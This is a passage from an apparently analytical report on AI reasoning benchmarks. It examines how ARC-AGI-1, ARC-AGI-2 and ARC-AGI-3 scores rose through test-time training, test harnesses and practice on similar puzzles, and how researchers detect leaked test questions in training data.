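| June 2026 | 89.2% (Claude Fable 5) | |
| September 2026 | 95.0% (GPT-6) | |
| Late 2026 | 95.8% (GPT-6.2) | 91.25% (Yi-Chia Chen) |

Smaller models scored much lower. Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 74.0% on ARC-AGI-1 in October 2026 but 23.5% on ARC-AGI-2, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B scored 87.5% on the first and 42.4% on the second. These drops are weak evidence that the models trained on the older puzzles, because the newer ones are harder.

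The contest is the cleaner test of the two. Entries run without internet access, so commercial models cannot take part and no company's servers receive the private puzzles. Entries also face tight limits of 12 hours for 240 puzzles on four graphics processors, or three minutes per puzzle, according to the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes another system built for the contest. In 2025 the second- and third-place teams scored 16.53% and 12.64%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% a year later. Chen's 91.25% won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026).

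### Three ways to raise the score

Test-time training was behind the winning contest entries of 2024 and 2025. It adjusts a model's parameters separately for each new puzzle. A typical system works like this:

1. It takes the puzzle's example pairs, hides one of the outputs, and uses the other pairs as worked examples.
2. It makes many variants of this exercise by rotating and reflecting the grids and swapping the colours. Rotations and reflections alone give eight versions.
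3. It trains the model briefly to produce the hidden outputs.
4. It answers the real test input in several rotated or recoloured versions, reverses those changes, and submits the answers that come up most often.

Jack Cole and Mohammad Osman, who did well in several of the contests, measured how much these steps improve accuracy in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025). They started with a model already trained on ARC puzzles. Answering several versions of each puzzle and voting on the results raised accuracy on the private ARC-AGI-1 set 2.6-fold, and training on each puzzle then roughly tripled it.

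A refinement loop lets a model correct its own work without changing the model. In the company Poetiq's version, the model writes a program to carry out the puzzle's rule. As The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* explains, Poetiq's software then runs the program, checks the results against the known outputs of the puzzle's example pairs, and has the model fix any errors. Once the program reproduces all of those outputs, the software runs it on the test input. With this loop, Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. The 31% had therefore understated what the same model could do with better elicitation. Outside such puzzles, people often have no known outputs to check against.

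Reasoning models do something similar in their chains of thought, where they propose a rule, test it on the examples and try another if it fails. The amount of reasoning can vary greatly. Chollet and colleagues report that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that reasons for longer, both solved the same ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, but Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning and Deep Think used 138,000.

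The third method is to generate practice puzzles. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a generator that makes each puzzle from a layout, a selector and an action. The layout might be a hollow yellow rectangle with red markers around and inside it, the selector might pick the objects inside the rectangle, and the action might turn them green. A different selector, such as "objects above the line", gives a different puzzle. Fifty of each part would give 125,000 combinations, though not all of them would make sense.

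A language model can also invent the puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a procedure that can produce millions of them: ask a model for new puzzles, have it solve them, check the solutions automatically, train the model on its reasoning, and repeat. The contest teams worked on a similar scale. NVARC, a team of NVIDIA researchers, made about 103,000 synthetic puzzles and expanded its collection into 3.2 million variants. Its fine-tuned model had only 4 billion parameters and beat much larger ones. The system in the *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* had more than 2.3 million synthetic puzzles to train a model of about 200 million parameters.

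If a developer generates millions of rules for training, most rules in the private test set will resemble at least one of them. A solver can therefore practise for a puzzle whose rule is new, which Chollet had assumed was impossible.

### Evidence for general reasoning

The jump in scores required the ability to compute at length on a new problem. If models had only stored solutions, they should do well even when they answer immediately. But GPT-4o scored 5% after the public puzzles had been online for years, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 if they did not reason first.

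This is good evidence against memorised answers but much weaker evidence against practice on similar puzzles. A developer who trains a model on generated puzzles trains it on chains of reasoning about them, as in the procedure above, so any skill the model gains this way would also appear only when it reasons.

It is harder to explain by practice on coloured grids why the same kind of model has also progressed in other fields. Chollet and colleagues mention the gold-medal scores at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and a perfect result at a world programming contest. They accept that reasoning models can adapt to somewhat unfamiliar problems, and in 2024 Chollet had called o3 a genuine breakthrough. But they argue that this reasoning works only in areas that the model's training data covers well and where software can check the answers. Mathematics and programming meet those conditions,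 and so do ARC puzzles once developers have trained models on enough of them. On this view, the two explanations are compatible, because models have learned to reason but need a lot of practice in each area before they reason well there.

Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Mondorf and colleagues recorded the internal activity of Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, after it had read a puzzle's examples. They compared this activity with the activity for two other puzzles, one that used the same operation (such as recolouring or moving objects) and one that did not. In the model's middle layers, the puzzle with the same operation was the closer match 73.4% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure was still 71.6% when they compared only puzzles that looked alike. So the model seems to represent a puzzle's operation as well as its appearance. They have not shown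 that it uses this information to find the answer, and a model could have learned such categories from practice puzzles.

### Evidence for practice on similar puzzles

The ARC Prize Foundation thinks that training on similar puzzles inflated scores on both tests. In December 2025 it wrote that models were overfitting, meaning that they had learned the puzzles' particular style too well. In the April 2026 version of *ARC-AGI-3*, it said it believed that frontier models had trained on so many ARC-like puzzles that the private ones were no longer new to them. It could not tell whether developers had done this on purpose. Its view deserves some weight because a benchmark's owner has little to gain from saying that its test no longer works, but the foundation has not seen the training data.

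Its only published direct evidence is a line from Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." The foundation's prompt contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet 3 stands for green and 6 for magenta in the official ARC puzzles. This is unlikely to be luck, because even picking two different colours at random from ARC's own ten would match both numbers only one time in 90.

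The line shows that Gemini 3 had seen ARC material and recognised the format, but little else. The public puzzles and their colours have been online since 2019, so a model could pick up the colour code from ordinary web pages without deliberate training. Knowing that 3 is green also doesn't help anyone find a puzzle's rule. Chollet and colleagues admit they cannot say how much the overfitting raised the scores.

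A more direct check is to test models on new puzzles. Mondorf and colleagues used their generator to make 1,600 puzzles based on the 16 concepts in ConceptARC. ConceptARC is a simpler collection of ARC-style puzzles that has been public since 2023. Eight open reasoning models averaged 54.39% on the public collection and 31.18% on the new one. But the new puzzles may be harder. In the counting puzzles, for example, the new set shows the count as coloured stripes on top of the input grid, while the old set usually uses separate bars. The models also ranked in much the same order on both sets.

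A second result from the same experiment does not depend on how hard the new puzzles are. Each puzzle had ten test inputs. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of all test inputs right. It solved at least one of the ten for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%. It would have solved all ten for about 63% of the puzzles if it had always gotten either all or none of a puzzle's inputs right, and for only about 1% if its successes had been spread at random. The model seems to have often found a rule that worked for only some inputs. An official ARC puzzle may have just one test input, and then a partly correct rule can earn full credit. The experiment tested mid-sized open models, though, and the frontier models that score 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 may be more consistent.

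Small specialised systems can do well on these tests with little or no general knowledge. Mondorf's team trained a network of 18 million parameters from scratch on their new puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it got 17.59% of the test inputs right. With 24, it got 77.4%, more than any of the eight reasoning models. The extra examples followed the same rules as the test inputs, which is closer practice than a developer could get for the private ARC puzzles. But Faisal also reports that a model of 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. A year earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 had led the commercial models with about the same score.

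Some of the puzzles can be solved without a neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a program that searches for the simplest rule that fits the examples, using hand-written pattern detectors. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with NVARC's system, it scored 31.53% in the contest, compared with 24.03% for NVARC's original entry.

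Chen's 91.25% is the most important result of this kind. Leaked answers cannot explain it, because the puzzles were private and the system ran offline. But the system was a contest entry built to solve ARC puzzles, and its success means that we can no longer infer broad ability from a high score on ARC-AGI-2. It does not prove that frontier models got their scores in the same way.

### Melanie Mitchell's objections

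Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute who helped create ConceptARC, wrote *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* the day after OpenAI announced the o3 result. She called the result amazing but pointed out that ARC had interested her because a solver was supposed to need little or no training on such puzzles, only a few examples of each, and not much computing. The 2024 contest winners met none of these conditions. OpenAI had trained the o3 preview on about 300 of the public puzzles, and it used an enormous amount of computing.

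The complaint about computing is now much weaker. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per puzzle, and NVARC had scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle.

Her point about training has held up better. Chollet provided the public training puzzles to teach solvers the format and basic ideas, so OpenAI broke no rule by using them, and 300 puzzles is not many. But the test was meant to show whether a solver can manage without practice, and a high score no longer shows that once developers can train on millions of generated puzzles.

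Mitchell's main question was whether o3's solutions would carry over to new situations. She gave the example of a neural network that had mastered Breakout, a video game in which the player hits a ball with a paddle. When researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels, the network played far worse. It had apparently learned to match patterns of pixels to actions without learning the concept of a paddle.

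Her group then tested whether reasoning models solve ARC-style puzzles the way the designers intended. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave the 480 ConceptARC test items to o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and asked for the rule in words as well as the answer. Given the puzzles as numbers, o3 got 77.1% right, compared with 73% for people who saw them as pictures. Among the rules behind correct answers, the researchers judged that about 27% of o3's and about 7% of people's were wrong or relied on a pattern the designers had not intended.

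One of the puzzles, like the example at the start of this section, asked for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them, and return the second smallest, or the only one if there was just one. Claude treated the numbers as quantities, though they were only labels for colours. The rule still gave the right answer to that puzzle. It also fits all three pairs in the made-up example, but for the test row 6 2 8 it gives 6 instead of 2.

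The comparison with people is not quite fair. The people saw colours, so they could not have sorted numbers, and about 19% of their rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to judge. The models are also old now, and the researchers did not run them at the highest effort. More importantly, an unintended rule is not a sign of practice on similar puzzles, because Claude had to find its odd rule in the particular numbers it was given. That is a kind of reasoning, though not the kind Chollet wanted to measure. Beger and colleagues also report preliminary signs that models have adapted to the number code in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which would be better evidence for practice.

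When the models received pictures instead of numbers, their scores fell sharply. The best result was 29.2%, from o3 with programming tools. But o3 described the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, so it often found the rule and then drew the wrong answer. The picture score therefore understated the model's grasp of the concepts, whereas the number score had overstated it.

For ARC-AGI-1, the released o3 is the nearest thing to a controlled comparison. Scores rose from 5% to 53% without direct training on the puzzles, which is hard to explain unless models had become better at reasoning. ARC-AGI-2 has no such comparison. Scores rose from 3% to above 95% during a period when, the foundation believes, developers' models were training on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Systems built for the contest scored almost as high. A developer could measure the effect of similar puzzles by training two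 copies of a model, one with them and one without, and giving both the same unseen test, but the foundation cannot do this from outside.

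## How much of ARC-AGI-3's fall was the model, and how much the test setup?

Models took less than six months to pass ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the two puzzle tests. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. The model and the unpublished games were the same in both cases, so the effect of the test setup is easier to measure here than it was for ARC-AGI-2.

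### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games. ARC Prize published 25 of them as a demonstration and divided the rest equally between a semi-private set and a fully private one. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. The player gets no instructions, rules or stated goals (ARC Prize, *Announcing ARC-AGI-3*, 2026), and learns from the prompt only that this is a game, that the aim is to win, and how to reply.

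*Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the public games, ls20. The player carries a symbol to a goal, where it must match a target in shape and colour. Touching certain markers rotates or recolours the symbol. Each move uses energy, and each refuelling station works only once. The player has to discover all of this by trying things. Later levels combine rules introduced in earlier ones.

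The designers tried to make every game new. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, they treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate programs. They kept a game only if at least two of about ten untrained people finished it.

The score, Relative Human Action Efficiency, depends on how many actions a model needs. For each completed level it is

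min(1.15, (h/a)²)

where a is the model's number of actions and h is the human baseline, the median among people who completed that level. The second level of a game counts twice as much as the first, the third counts three times as much, and so on. A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a model cannot make up for an unfinished level by being very quick on the others.

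ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 cleared the first of seven levels of the game ka59 in 37 actions, then got stuck, and scored 2.04% for the game. Levels are weighted by their number, so the first carries 1/28 of the weight (1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28), and Opus 4.7 must have scored about 57% on it. The level score is the squared ratio of the human baseline to the model's action count, so the baseline must have been about 28 actions, since (28/37)² is about 57%.

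Squaring the ratio of human to model actions keeps the score low until a model nears human efficiency, then makes it rise quickly. A model that wins every game with twice the human number of actions gets only 25%, and halving its actions brings it to 100%. The foundation squares the ratio because giving half credit for twice the actions would hardly separate good play from mediocre play. A forum commenter, momom2, objects that the result is informative only near human performance. The complaint is fair, since most models scored below 1%. Part of the suddenness therefore comes from the scoring rule.

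The human score of 100% is that of a hypothetical player who clears every level at the median pace of those who cleared it. Actual players completed the public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%, based on the counts in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

### Official scores from March to November

The launch figures differ slightly between documents. The launch post gives 0.26% for frontier AI, while the April version of *ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.10% to 0.40% for the leading Google, OpenAI and xAI models. ARC Prize had revised its scoring in between. It changed the baseline for each level from the second-best player, which let one lucky run set the standard, to the median player. It also raised the cap on a level's score from 100% to 115%, so that one poor level would no longer spoil the score for an otherwise excellent game. ARC Prize puts the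 net effect at about half a point, which is enough to explain the higher top score.

The scores below are for the semi-private games. Most come from ARC Prize's running table.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| April | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| May | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness |
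| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100.00% |

ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the foundation only had time to test the model at high effort, at least one step below its maximum, so its score of 30.16% may be a little low. The running table gives one score per model without naming the harness. Its score for GPT-6 is the higher of the two results, so the November scores probably also come from the more generous harness.

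### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports two problems in the official harness, which staff found by looking through the model's attempts.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could still see its past moves and the short notes in its replies, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, about 42 frames fit within that limit. The human baseline for the public games averages 94 actions per level, so a model could lose access to the first frames of a level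 well before finishing it.

OpenAI then ran Sol with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's reasoning between actions. The other, compaction, summarises a long conversation and continues from the summary instead of deleting the beginning. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% while using a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

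The experiment also casts doubt on an earlier diagnosis. In its May analysis of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, ARC Prize had blamed the models for failing to work out how the whole game worked from the effects they saw. GPT-5.5 would name the right idea, then compare the game to Tetris, Frogger and Pong without settling on one. A player whose thoughts were erased after every move might behave the same way. But memory loss is a poor explanation for Opus 4.7's typical mistake, which was to settle on a wrong theory early and stick to it.

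### Schema and other custom harnesses

Schema, a harness from the start-up Impossible Research and two universities, does much more than restore the model's memory. It makes the model write a program that predicts what each action will do. The harness replays every recorded move through the program and reports any wrong predictions, which the model then fixes. Once the program fits the record, the model can use it to search for a winning sequence of moves. The harness then carries out the plan one action at a time and stops if a result differs from the prediction. Only moves in the real game count towards the score, so the model can try thousands of moves in its program without affecting its score.

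On the fifth level of ls20, Opus 4.8 needed 65 actions with Schema and 233 when Zeng and colleagues removed the search tools. On the ten longest public games, it scored 72.9% with the full system. Removing any one part, or replacing the program with prose notes, lowered the score to between 52.4% and 62.3%.

The first announcement, in July, as quoted by the Hacker News commenter westurner, reported 99% on the public games with Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures depended on reruns. Schema's designers ran Opus 4.8 first, reran every game where it scored below 80 with the stronger Fable 5, and kept the higher score. They did the same for Sol, using two effort levels.

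The September paper uses one model per run, so we can check how much the July rule matters. Opus 4.8 alone scored 86.1% and Fable 5 alone scored 99.2%. The July rule would replace six of Opus 4.8's games and raise the score to 96.8%. So the rule hides how much weaker Opus 4.8 is, but very high scores don't depend on it.

A bigger weakness is that Schema's designers could study the public games while they built it. ARC Prize did not verify the scores, and Zeng and colleagues could not use the unpublished games. The foundation had released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a public score proves. Schema does not do this. The models are also unlikely to have memorised the games, because their training data ends in January or February 2026, before the launch, though the foundation had released three games in a 2025 preview.

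*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) gives an idea of how much tuning on public games can inflate a system's score. Models wrote their own harnesses without human help and revised them twice after seeing results on five public games. Over 27 attempts, the average score rose by 8.4 points on those five games but by only 2.8 points on twenty others on which the models had received no feedback. The second gain was small enough to be chance. Even so, before any revision the harnesses had scored about the same on both groups, and the best came close to 100%. Some models can evidently build for themselves much of what Schema's designers supplied.

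Other groups soon matched Schema. In *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100% on the public games, finishing all 183 levels in 7,766 actions, less than half the human baseline. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, which lists unverified scores, includes two more systems at 99% or above, one of which cost $400 to run. It also includes a 13 March entry for an agent that searched its game logs with short programs and scored 50.2%, twelve days before the benchmark officially launched with scores below 1%.

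### Model against harness

The table below combines the official results with results from OpenAI and from Zeng and colleagues. P marks the public games and S the semi-private ones, so only cells with the same letter are directly comparable. A coding harness here means Claude Code or Codex, the general tools that Anthropic and OpenAI sell to programmers, which let a model keep notes and run programs.

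| Model | Official harness | Reasoning kept, history summarised | Coding harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% S | | 45.4% P | 86.1% P |
| Claude Fable 5 | about 20% P | | 58.7% P | 99.2% P |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% S, 13.3% P | 38.3% P | 62.3% P | 96.7% P |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% S | | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% S | 99.9% S | | |

ARC Prize has contradicted itself on which set is harder. In its paper, it describes the public games as materially easier. In its current testing policy, *ARC Prize Verified*, it describes them as harder and expects higher scores on the semi-private set. Sol's two official scores fit the paper better. Either way, a difference of a few points between the sets, or even fifteen, could not explain the gaps along the rows.

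Those gaps show that part of the older models' official failure came from the test setup. Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% officially. With an ordinary programming tool not built for these games, it scored 45.4%, close to OpenAI's estimate for the average person. Schema added another 41 points, but that gain is less clearly the model's own, because people devised the method of writing, checking and searching a simulator and built it into the software.

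The columns show that the models improved as well. In the official harness, Astra scored 55 points higher on the semi-private games in September than Sol did in July. With reasoning kept and history summarised, the gap was about 60 points, although Sol played the public games and Astra the semi-private ones. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is therefore too strong. But Constantin is right that the widely shared comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% uses a different harness for each model and makes the improvement look larger than it was.

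ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores at each level of reasoning effort. ARC Prize calls its own harness Standard and the version with OpenAI's memory features the Provider Adapter.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
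| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, more reasoning on each turn seems to have made up for some of the lost memory. With the adapter, reasoning effort hardly mattered. Oddly, Astra did twice as well in the Standard harness with no reasoning as with a little, probably because a model with private reasoning switched off has to think in its visible replies, which the harness carries forward.

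The bottom row also suggests that retained reasoning does not explain the whole gain. If Astra produced no private reasoning at that setting, the adapter had none to retain, yet the score still rose by 61 points. The obvious other candidate is summarising the history instead of deleting it, but the foundation did not test the two features separately.

The 99.9% run also cost less than the 62.7% run, at $18,817 (about $340 per game) compared with $26,098. The foundation had paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

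Astra used some of Schema's method without anyone building it into the harness. In the Standard harness, it kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact code it had invented, with entries such as "retract10 to2". When the foundation let it run programs in a harness from a Duke University team, it wrote a maze solver for one game, then added modules for fights and moving guards. *ARC-AGI-3* had predicted in April that good ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the models, as written-out chains of reasoning had earlier.

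### What counts as part of the model?

The foundation had practical reasons for using a bare harness. It wanted to know how a model copes with a task nobody has prepared it for, just as people enter the testing centre without a briefing. If a harness includes strategies for the games, the score partly reflects the designers' work. An early experiment supported this worry. Researchers at Duke built a harness when they could see only three of the games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, tr87, but left it at 0% on bp35. Using a single minimal harness also lets the foundation compare models from different companies.

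OpenAI replied that no test measures a model alone. It said its models are trained to retain their private reasoning and work from summaries, and its customers use them that way, so a harness that removes both tests a setup that nobody uses. The company blog Noqta argues more broadly that no harness is neutral, because every choice about memory or tools helps some models more than others.

On the narrower question of memory, OpenAI has the better argument. The foundation's own comparison with a walk-in test taker supports it, since people remember what they were thinking one move ago. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also raises the possibility that the foundation's official harness connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If so, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol in July came from the difference in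 interfaces.

Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder, he ruled out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but allowed general settings that a company did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. He acknowledged that comparisons become less equal when each company has its own settings, but found this acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both kinds of score and labels the harness.

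The line is hard to apply to some custom systems. When the company Symbolica announced a high score just after the launch and described its harness as general, Chollet replied in *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a discussion started by lairv, that the prompts were entirely specific to the benchmark. The prompt in *VISTA* (2026), another harness, names no game and gives away no rules, but it tells the model to use as few actions as possible. The official prompt omits this instruction, although the score depends on the number of actions. Schema is harder still to place, because it also helped on two other tests of unknown environments. On DiG-bench, a collection of text games with hidden rules, it raised the number of public games that Astra won at medium effort from 11 to 19 out of 21. It is a general method for one kind of problem, which fits neither of Chollet's categories well.

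### Did developers train for these games?

Better harnesses cannot explain why scores rose in the official harness, but practice on similar games might. Opus 5 and Astra are the first models in the table above with training data from after ARC-AGI-3's launch, when every developer could see the format. In The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Guanghan Ning reports results from Witness, a private test of interactive puzzle games. Opus 5 improved on Opus 4.8 by much less on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and did no better than Fable 5 or the Chinese model Kimi K3. It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

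Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of this type, though he later stressed that Opus 5 had also improved more broadly. Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, replied that one bad result on an unusual game could be an isolated failure.

Zeng and colleagues collected conflicting results from two newer tests. DiG-bench came out in August, after Opus 5. Opus 5 won 71.4% of the 70 games, compared with 25.7% for GPT-5.5 and 22.9% for Kimi K3. That looks like a real gain in discovering hidden rules, which is hard to reconcile with the tie on Witness. MazeBench, a large three-dimensional world with 100 gems to collect, shows no such gain. Without programming tools, Opus 5 collected 1.3% of the gems, about the same as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

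The evidence of wider ability is better for Astra. Under the same conditions, it collected 14% of the gems and visited 103 of the 256 rooms, while no other model had visited more than 12. MazeBench appeared in July, after Astra's training data ends. Its developer could still have trained it on other exploration games, but that training would at least have carried over to a new and much larger game. Astra is still far from mastering MazeBench, where the best human players have found 80 gems.

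### Good at ARC-AGI-2, bad at ARC-AGI-3

Many smaller models now do well on the static puzzles and almost nothing on the games. These scores are from ARC Prize's running table.

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Inkling 2 Small | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October) | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.1% | 2.11% |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 61.8% | 0.17% |
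| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 61.3% | 2.82% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small scored two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 but 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. If a high score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles reflected a general ability to work out unfamiliar rules, more of that ability should carry over to the ARC-AGI-3 games. The gap fits the foundation's belief that developers trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. It doesn't prove that belief, because a model might be good at finding rules but bad at other skills that only the games require, such as choosing what to try next and keeping track of a plan over hundreds of moves.

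The harness may also be holding some of these models back, though weaker models seem to gain less from a better harness. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports that Opus 4.7 scored only 5.2% on the public games in OpenClaw, a harness with memory and programming tools. In Lehmann and Vahdati's study, three of the nine combinations of model and effort stayed near zero with harnesses the models had written for themselves. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs, which entered a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model in the foundation's contest, found that hand-made tools hurt its results. The team credited its progress to better base models and to showing the model pictures.

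Still, Opus 4.8 won 22 of the 25 public games with Schema, even though its official score was 1.5%, lower than those of four of the five weak models in the table. Nobody could have predicted that result from the official score alone. Running the smaller models in a coding harness on the same games would be a cheap way to find out whether they would improve too.

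## How can leaked questions and gamed scoring be told apart from real ability?

Outsiders can rerun the public ARC-AGI-3 games in a better harness, but they can rarely see what a developer trained a model on. Researchers check for leaked test questions by searching training data for matching text, testing whether a model recognises the questions, or writing new questions of the same difficulty. Each method misses some leaks, and none is designed to catch a model that exploits the scoring software.

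### Searching for overlap

The simplest search for leaked questions looks for exact matches in the training data. For GPT-3, OpenAI looked for runs of 13 words shared by a test question and the training data. For GPT-4, it looked for matching strings of 50 characters. This kind of search finds copied questions but usually misses reworded ones, and only people with access to the training data can run it.

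Outsiders can search the web instead, since models train on much of it. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) searched for 513 questions from the multiple-choice test MMLU. It flagged 13.8% of them because the search results contained both the correct answer and a good part of the question's wording. It also estimated that leaks added about four points to models' accuracy, but it calculated this figure rather than measuring it, multiplying a model's accuracy by the share of flagged questions and by a fixed factor of 0.4.

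A question on the web may never have entered a model's training data, or may have entered it without helping the model answer. To measure how much leaked questions help, researchers have to deliberately add some to a model's training data.

### Leaking MATH on purpose

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained dozens of small language models, with 34 million to 344 million parameters, from scratch on web text. They mixed in 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained one model for each combination of size and number of copies, so small differences could be due to chance.

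They measured both the models' scores and their loss, which is how badly a model predicts the text of the correct solutions. The loss L depends on training compute C:

L = E + A · C^(−α)

Here A and α are fitted constants, and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. For clean training data, Schaeffer and colleagues estimated E at 3.594. With a single copy of the test set in the training data, almost all the models had a loss below 3.594, the estimated limit of what more compute could achieve with clean data. With 316 copies, E fell to 0.035.

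With up to 10 copies, scores stayed near those of the clean models, but at about 100 copies they jumped. A leak can therefore also produce a sudden pass, similar to the "emergent abilities" described earlier, where an all-or-nothing score hid steady improvement.

The leak was large relative to the training data, though. One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up about 2% of the roughly 6.9 billion tokens used to train the largest model, and about 20% of the smallest model's training data. In a training set of 10 trillion tokens, 100 copies would be about 0.001%. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect of the leak.

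The high scores came from memorised text. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, no model solved more than 0.04%, or two problems in 5,000. But models of this size that haven't seen the test can't solve MATH problems either, so these models could score only by reciting what they had memorised. A larger model might learn a method from a leaked solution and use it on other problems, which this experiment could not detect.

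Schaeffer and colleagues also found an easy way to check for memorised solutions. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong token can stop a model from reproducing the rest of a memorised solution. The check worked best on long solutions and would probably miss a model that had memorised only the final answers.

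### Reworded and equivalent questions

A training example can also give away a test question without sharing its wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call an example a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test question. They looked for such duplicates in the published training data of the model Olmo 3, covering 1% of the data from its general training and all the data from its later training.

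For each test question, software picked out the training texts closest in meaning, and a language model judged which were duplicates. The model found at least one duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 75.9% of the programming contest problems in CodeForces. No standard overlap filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Olmo 3's developers had filtered its training data, but it still contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which they had reported scores. They have since fixed the error.

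The "at least one" figures are fragile because they depend on a second check by a stronger model. In a hand-checked sample, the judge wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of the texts that were not duplicates, and at that rate almost every problem would get a false alarm among 100 candidates. Stronger evidence is that the single closest text was a duplicate for 28.4% of the CodeForces problems. For MBPP, whether a duplicate counts as a leak is also debatable. One of its problems asks for a function that flattens a nested list, which is a common exercise for people learning to program.

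Spiesberger and colleagues then measured how duplicates affect scores. They split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. For MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories, the table gives the best of three sets of equivalent questions.

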